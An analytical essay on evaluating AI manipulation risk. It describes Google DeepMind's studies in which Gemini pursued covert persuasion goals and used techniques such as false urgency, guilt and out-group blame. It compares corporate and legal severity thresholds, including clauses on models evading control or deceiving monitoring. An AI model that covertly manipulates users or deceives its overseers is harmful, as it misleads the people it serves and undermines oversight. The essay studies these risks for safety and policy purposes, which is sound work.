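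The difficulty is probably where to set the threshold. Gemini already changes people's minds in experiments, so every new model might exceed a low threshold, in which case the company couldn't use it to identify the dangerous ones. To set a higher threshold, the company would have to estimate how much real harm follows from a given change of opinion, and nobody has a good estimate.

### What the nine studies measured

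Akbulut and colleagues published the fullest account of Google DeepMind's method in March 2026. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in total, one study for each combination of three subjects (policy, finance and health) and three countries (the US, the UK and India). Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly divided them into three roughly equal groups. One group read cards that argued for one side. The other two talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal in both groups and was instructed to manipulate in one of them.

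The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards participants gave their view again and could act on it. They could sign a petition or donate part of a £3 bonus, stake a £1 bonus on the investments they had chosen, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. Amounts in the other countries were similar. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

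The table shows the share of participants who did each thing. The rows on changed minds include only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the AI.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
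| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance. Among people who already leaned towards the fund it was promoting, 49% of those who talked with the manipulative version moved much further towards the fund, compared with 17% of those who read the cards.

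It had much less effect on actions. The difference in donations could be due to chance, and neither version detectably changed what people did in the health studies. The finance result is also ambiguous, because a long conversation may make people confident enough to stake a bonus, whichever fund they prefer.

Some of the variation comes from the cards. In the health studies, the cards took the form of reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than those on policy or finance did. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because of its safety training. The same model can therefore look more or less dangerous depending on how persuasive the cards are.

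Results in India also differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health, though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. Testing in one country therefore does not reliably predict the risk in another.

### Why more manipulation didn't mean more influence

Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to check every reply Gemini gave in the policy studies for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version that only had a covert goal. The two versions still did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded or got to act.

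In the health studies, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share who switched supplements from 41% to 55%. In the finance studies, the instructions led the model to strengthen people's existing preferences more often, but made no significant difference to how many people switched funds.

Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed. Those in which it blamed an out-group, or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, were more likely to change beliefs. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little.

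The count is uncertain. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labeled, but on a harder set it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. The human raters and experts often disagreed too.

This rules out the cheapest safety test, which would be to count manipulative sentences without human participants. It also means that training a model not to manipulate may not make it much less persuasive.

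### How Gemini stayed below the level

Google DeepMind made its decision about Gemini 3 Pro before the large study came out. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) relied on a smaller experiment with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with an AI that had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read cards.

According to the report, Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the cards did on most measures. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Its results were not close to the alert threshold, a lower mark meant to give warning before a model reaches the level itself. The company therefore concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level and that it could release the model.

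The comparison with the older model may have included too few people to show whether Gemini 3 Pro was noticeably more persuasive. In the later study, each measure of belief applied to only about half of the participants. If the same was true in this comparison, at most about 200 people per model contributed to each result, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 10 percentage points between the models.

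Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the highest odds ratio in the model's manipulation tests was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. The odds are the number of people who changed their minds divided by the number who didn't, and the ratio is the odds for people who talked with the AI divided by the odds for those who read the cards. If 30% of people who read the cards changed their minds, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 61% of those who talked with the AI did.

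Neither document gives the alert threshold, so outsiders can't judge how close 3.6 is to it. A month later, Akbulut and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 4.8 for Gemini 3 Pro on one of the finance measures. The company's highest figure evidently depends on which topics it tests.

The same report's conclusion about cyberattacks is much easier to check. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. It then failed all 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks, so Google DeepMind concluded that it was still below the level. Readers can disagree with that conclusion, but they can see what the model would have had to do to change it.

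Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalization and harm to democracy, and rated few of its replies as overtly harmful. But Kowal and colleagues found that the model nearly always complied when they told it to argue for extreme acts. These results could both be right if few of the 75,000 prompts were that direct. The level concerns how well a model can manipulate, rather than how readily it agrees to do so.

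Google DeepMind now examines manipulation in more depth. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, more than to CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. But the chapter on safeguards against misuse covers tests for only those two risks. A model that had reached the manipulation threshold would also need tested safeguards against manipulation, so Argon probably stayed below it. Later that month Google introduced a stronger model, described in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). The framework requires a new assessment of a later version only if its abilities have grown enough to cast doubt on the earlier decision.

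### From a food supplement to a massacre

Taken literally, the first half of the definition may already describe Gemini 3 Pro. The company counts finance as a high-stakes subject, and raising the share of people who switch funds from 35% to 65% is a substantial change. The company's conclusion that the model hasn't reached the threshold therefore depends on the second half, about severe harm, which no ethical experiment can test directly.

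Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their argument that mild harms can add up across a society is plausible for financial losses. Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot where to put their savings, and slanted answers lead an extra 10% of them into a bad fund, where each loses £10,000. The total loss is £10 billion, which is about the British threshold for a catastrophe even if nobody dies. The effect in the experiment was three times as large as this extra 10%.

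However, the participants were dividing an imaginary £1,000 and could stake at most £1 of real money. People investing their life savings have more reason to check the advice. If caution cut the effect from 10% to 1%, the loss would be £1 billion.

Mild harms don't add up to violence in the same way. A million people choosing the wrong supplement is not equivalent to one murder. Someone who lets a chatbot pick a sleeping tablet may have no tendency to hurt anyone. Only 421 people talked to the AI in the experiment Google DeepMind used for Gemini 3 Pro, so the experiment could have missed even a serious harm that affected one user in 140.

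Ethical limits also made the manipulation milder than a real attacker's might be. The researchers ran separate conversations with an AI playing the participant, partly so they could give Gemini more aggressive instructions than they could with people. Gemini used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its replies there, about twice the rate with human participants, though simulated people also behave differently from real ones.

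The researchers explained the deception to participants straight afterwards, with a video and a compulsory quiz. This was right, but it meant the studies couldn't measure how long the effects would have lasted. The researchers also tested participants one at a time, so they missed the kind of group effect that probably helped RTLM.

These limits affect the result in both directions. Paid participants with little at stake are probably easier to sway than people making real decisions. But the experiments exclude months of contact, the most vulnerable users and the cruelest methods. Reassuring results in such a test are fair evidence that a model's average influence hasn't jumped, but weak evidence that nobody could use the model to recruit a chemist or incite a militia.

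Google DeepMind's work on cyberattacks suggests a way to narrow the gap. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, divided each into steps, and asked experts what each step had cost and how much of it AI could take over. It could do the same with Aum's recruitment of scientists or Russia's hiring of saboteurs. Researchers could then test a model on individual steps, such as keeping a hesitant stranger in conversation for weeks, without asking anyone to commit a crime.

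## How other severity thresholds would treat manipulation

Google DeepMind's framework doesn't specify how much harm counts as severe. Two American state laws do, and their thresholds are much lower than the one in the British definition of a catastrophe. The laws still exclude most manipulation, because they count only harm that a model causes in certain listed ways.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

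SB 53 has been in force in California since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a frontier safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

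- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The incident also has to involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
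- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, explains that the amendment replaced New York's earlier definition of harm with California's. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, so a false report that cut a company's market value by billions would not qualify by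 itself.

California's law excludes much more manipulation through its list of covered conduct than through its severity threshold, which rarely rules it out. The threshold of 50 people is one-twentieth of the British figure and includes serious injuries. An earlier draft that the California State Assembly analyzed set it at 100. Suppose a chatbot had recruited Aum's chemist, who then made sarin without AI's help. The subway attack would probably have hurt enough people to meet the threshold, but recruiting a chemist isn't expert-level help with a weapon.

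Some manipulation qualifies. Theft "by false pretense" means theft by deceit, so a fraud that a model ran by itself would count if a single incident cost the victims more than $1 billion. A model that talked an employee into removing its restrictions might count as evading control. Companies in both states must also report when a model deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

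Incitement is a harder case. In many legal systems, someone who encourages a murder can be guilty of it, so a lawyer could argue that a chatbot that urged its users to kill did something that would be murder if a human did it. That argument applies only if the chatbot acted without meaningful human oversight, so it would probably fail if a militia ran the chatbot. The two laws may therefore cover a chatbot that incites a massacre because of a malfunction, but not one that a militia uses to do so on purpose. Criminal law already covers the militia, but that doesn't require the chatbot's maker to assess the risk beforehand.

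California's definition of catastrophic risk may be slow to change. The state's Department of Technology has to consider each year whether the definitions of frontier models and developers need updating, but that review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in annual reports starting in 2028.

### Meta, xAI and the European code

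Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI drew on these four criteria for its own five. Meta applied them to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons, but did not include manipulation. A model reached the highest level only if it would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta described. Persuasion would be difficult to place at that level, because a propagandist or cult leader could usually attempt the same thing with a slightly worse chatbot.

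xAI does test for harmful manipulation, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) puts it beside weapons and hacking as one of three dangerous capabilities. The company's concern is that models with superhuman skill at manipulating beliefs could power large disinformation campaigns or damage society's ability to work out what is true. Its only test is a word game called MakeMeSay. Grok has 15 turns to get another AI model to say a secret codeword, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model's persuasive ability posed no significant risk. The card gives no score at which the company would have concluded otherwise.

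The game is a poor guide to how Grok affects people, because Grok 4 also did badly at it but still strengthened people's belief in conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiment. Another result in the card is more relevant to a slanted chatbot. When xAI used the system prompt to encourage misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI says this is because the newer model is better at following such instructions.

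The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies signing its safety chapter agree to assess.

### A warning line at 60%

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a numerical threshold for persuasion itself. A model enters the "yellow zone" if it succeeds in more than 60% of its attempts to persuade. The lab recommends safety reviews and restrictions on use for such models. Developers would have to withdraw a model in the "red zone" or suspend its development.

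To measure the rate, the lab had 8,913 people discuss topics such as nuclear energy and a ban on disposable plastics with AI models. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after a conversation of more than five turns. The model posed as a helpful assistant while steering them away from their original view, and the lab counted any movement in the intended direction as a success.

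Only Claude 4 Sonnet passed the 60% line with human participants, at 63.1%. The other models in the results ranged from 41.1% to 58.3%. The lab's statement that nearly all models passed refers to experiments with another AI model as the target, which was much easier to persuade. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate in those experiments was 93.7%. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models for an updated edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, again with an AI as the target. All ten passed, with rates of 82–99% when they tried to reverse an attitude and 65–94% when they tried to change a vote. These results are useful for judging whether AI agents can manipulate one another, but they don't show that nearly every model can persuade 60% of people.

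Even with human participants, the rate is a weak measure of severity. Someone who goes from 3 to 4 on plastic bans counts the same as someone who goes from 1 to 10. The rate also includes people who would have changed their answer after any conversation, because the lab doesn't subtract a control group's results.

Suppose one model persuades 65% of its users to shift their opinion on plastics by one point. That puts it in the yellow zone. Suppose a second model has no effect on almost all of its users but leads one in a million to kill somebody. Its success rate is 0.0001%, and with a billion users it would cause 1,000 killings.

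A persuasion rate is practical because a company can measure it before release. A threshold based on harm also needs a proxy test, but for weapons the proxy can be closely related to the harm itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 25 percentage points on how much a model may raise an attacker's chance of success. If an attack with a biological weapon succeeds, people are likely to die, whereas successful persuasion may only give someone a slightly better opinion of nuclear power.

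The lab's experiments consist of single conversations, so they don't test its red line, which concerns severe or autonomous mass manipulation. Testing it would require evidence from long studies in realistic settings, which Google DeepMind also lacks.

### Berkeley's broader definition

Raman and her co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote their recommendations for companies that had promised in Seoul to say when a risk becomes intolerable, and for governments that might set the limits instead. They don't think companies should set the limits alone, because companies and the public may accept different amounts of risk.

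Their definition of intolerable risk is much wider than the state laws'. Besides harm to public safety and economic loss, it covers severe harm to human rights, greater inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm can come from a chain of events or from several failures at once, so the definition doesn't require a single disaster.

The specific thresholds they recommend are narrower. Two cover persuasion and manipulation. The first is for AI-assisted methods of stealing information or cloning identities that outpace existing methods and make fraud succeed. The second is for misinformation that causes "immediate severe harms" and could do more damage as it spreads, such as false information about vaccines during a pandemic. In a separate category for toxic content, a model crosses the threshold if its output is strongly linked to inciting large-scale physical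 violence.

Raman and colleagues want thresholds that prevent severe harm. But some of their wording, such as output "causing" severe harm, describes harm that has already occurred, which nobody can observe before release. They suggest making such thresholds more precise with figures for how far misinformation spreads and how many people engage with it, but they leave the figures blank. Their detailed case study is about false information that spreads without any intent to deceive, which is a different problem from a chatbot told to manipulate people.

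### Four examples

The table applies these tests to four kinds of harm. The first is a chatbot campaign that does what RTLM did in Rwanda, and the third is the hypothetical hundred attacks by chatbot users. The entries for Meta use its 2025 criteria, although Meta did not apply them to manipulation.

| Example | California and New York | Meta | Raman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement to mass killing | Probably excluded, because incitement isn't on the list and people direct the campaign | Probably excluded as not net new, since radio served the purpose in 1994 | Admitted as incitement to large-scale violence |
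| A swung national election | Excluded, because the result itself causes no deaths, injuries or property damage | Probably excluded as neither catastrophic nor irremediable | Doubtful, because the harm has to be immediate |
| A hundred separate attacks | Excluded, unless a single attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | Doubtful, because scattered attacks may not be catastrophic | Admitted if the attacks together count as large-scale violence |
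| A slow loss of public trust | Excluded, because there is no incident | Excluded unless nobody can restore the trust | Within the broad definition, but excluded by the need for immediate harm |

A persuasion rate can't distinguish between these examples. A model with a rate of 65% would be in Shanghai's yellow zone whether someone used it to incite a massacre or to promote recycling. OpenAI's criteria would exclude roughly the same cases as Meta's, and would also require the danger to be measurable. Google DeepMind's level could cover the first two examples, depending on what the company means by "severe".

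The exclusion of mass incitement is the hardest to defend. Tens of thousands of deaths would exceed every numerical threshold, but the laws would not count them because of who directed the chatbot. Meta's net-new criterion is easier to justify when it excludes a government's campaign, and it might not exclude one run by a small group.

A better reason to exclude the hundred attacks is that the single-incident rule keeps out steady harm from widely used products. If the laws counted a year's deaths instead of those in one incident, a product with a billion users would exceed the 50-person threshold by contributing to the death of just over one user in 20 million. Cars and painkillers would easily exceed it. To cover simultaneous attacks set off by one faulty update, lawmakers could count harms with a common cause as one incident.

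### Catastrophe without a severe event

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that looking only for sudden disasters misses a second route to catastrophe. Existential risk means human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover, which is far worse than anything in the table. In what she calls the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken the systems a society uses to cope with trouble. A modest shock then starts failures that spread from one weakened system to the next.

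She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Personalized AI propaganda has left people almost unable to discuss public affairs rationally, and each success makes them easier to manipulate the next time. Surveillance has spread, AI has eliminated many jobs, and household devices have become easy to hack. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. The distrust that years of propaganda created makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into war.

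In this scenario, manipulation lowers the share of harm that others prevent, which is the last factor in the harm chain. It kills almost nobody directly. If a society normally prevents 90% of the harm a disaster could do, and distrust lowers this to 60%, the harm that gets through rises from 10% to 40%, so every later disaster does four times as much harm. A company that sorted the deaths by cause would list them under the cyberattack, and its estimate for manipulation would still be zero.

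The story is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and depends on many other things going wrong. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity by saying that today's world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. But connections also let countries send each other food, engineers and vaccines, so it is unclear whether they make a permanent collapse more likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios that discusses hers, grants that such scenarios make the analysis of existential risk more realistic.

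The most serious practical objection is that a threshold without a countable event can't trigger anything. Suppose the share of people who trust election results falls from 70% to 60% over ten years, during which companies release 100 models. If AI caused the whole decline, the average model would be responsible for a tenth of a percentage point, which no ordinary survey could detect. At each release, the company could truthfully say its model had made no measurable difference. Other causes, such as a politician who keeps claiming fraud, would make it even harder to assign blame.

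Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that nobody can track so many small effects. She agrees that the problem is complex and replies that societies need better monitoring, with early warnings and simulations of how the harms interact. She compares the problem to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. But climate scientists can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide, and nobody has an equivalent unit for manipulation. She leaves open where the critical thresholds would lie.

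Still, a gradual trend can also serve as a trigger. A central bank raises interest rates when inflation gets too high, even though no single price increase is to blame. A regulator could similarly respond to a sustained fall in trust, for example by ordering audits of every popular chatbot. An individual company can't do much with such a trigger, because holding back its own model wouldn't reverse a decline that its competitors were also causing. Kasirzadeh proposes a similar division of labor, in which sector-by-sector bodies would watch for accumulating harm, as financial regulators do, while a central authority would oversee the most advanced AI.

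A company's threshold could still reduce the danger by preventing the final shock, which in her story is a cyberattack that existing frameworks already cover. But in a fragile enough society, a storm or a bank failure might have the same effect.

### Three possible thresholds for manipulation

The simplest proposal is to apply the same threshold of deaths or financial losses to manipulation as to other risks. Lawmakers in California and New York could do this by adding incitement and recruitment to their lists of conduct, whether or not a human directs the model. The main advantage is consistency, because a company couldn't dismiss 50 deaths from incitement while preparing for 50 from a cyberattack. Lost elections and lost trust still wouldn't count unless they led to violence or large financial losses.

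To apply this threshold before release, a company would need evidence on each step leading from the model to a specific harm. It could measure how well the model kept simulated recruits engaged, then combine that with data on how many real recruits had gone on to act in past campaigns. After release, the best evidence would come from comparing people with more and less exposure, as Yanagizawa-Drott did. A chatbot company could make that comparison more easily than a radio station could, because chatbot companies often release new versions to some users before others. The company would also need police or court records, which would raise serious privacy problems.

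A second proposal would count lasting damage to institutions even if nobody died. This would cover a ruling party that used a slanted chatbot to keep winning elections. Such damage is hard to define without taking sides. Raman and colleagues' definition includes an "unwelcome alteration of values", which could describe the effect of almost any successful social movement. The abolition of slavery, for example, was unwelcome to slaveholders. It would be safer to count only the loss of a society's means of correcting mistakes, such as courts that can overrule the government, newspapers that can criticize it and elections it can lose.

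The evidence would have to show both that an institution had lost such a power and that AI had contributed. Independent experts could document the loss by recording, for instance, whether a government still obeyed court rulings. Showing AI's contribution would require audits of what popular chatbots told voters, along with experiments over several elections to see whether the effect lasted. A government that benefited from the manipulation would have a strong reason to obstruct this work, so the people assessing the evidence would need to be independent of it. Even then, most of the evidence would become available only after the damage had occurred.

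A third proposal is to estimate expected harm and give more weight to harm that people can't undo. Raman and colleagues recommend both parts of this. They would combine the likelihood of a harm with its size, and treat irreversible effects of misinformation as more severe than reversible ones. A simple version is:

weighted harm = probability × size of the harm × share that nobody can undo

If victims of a $10 billion fraud recover 80% of their losses, it would count as $2 billion. Deaths would always count in full. Scattered attacks and swung elections could both qualify under this method without causing sudden, concentrated destruction.

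But the election example shows how much the answer depends on guesses. Suppose a slanted chatbot has a 10% chance of swinging an election, the winner has a 5% chance of ending free elections, and the assessors judge that outcome to be as bad as 20,000 deaths. The weighted harm is equivalent to 100 deaths. Changing the 5% to 0.5% lowers the figure to 10, and changing it to 20% raises it to 400. A company with a limit of 50 could reach either decision by choosing its assumptions. Comparing lost freedom to deaths also requires a moral judgment that experiments can't settle.

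The evidence for this threshold would include records of how often disputed elections led to lasting authoritarian rule, how much money fraud victims recovered, and how quickly false beliefs faded after a correction. Such records leave very wide margins of error for rare events. One study cited by Raman and colleagues estimated that a laboratory accident could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and other researchers contested that estimate.

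Of the three, the deaths-and-dollars threshold is best suited to deciding whether to delay a release, because a company can tie it to specific scenarios and outsiders can check the company's reasoning. Expected harm would be more useful for deciding which scenarios to study first, where a rough ranking is enough. A public body has to track damage to institutions over years and across every company's models.
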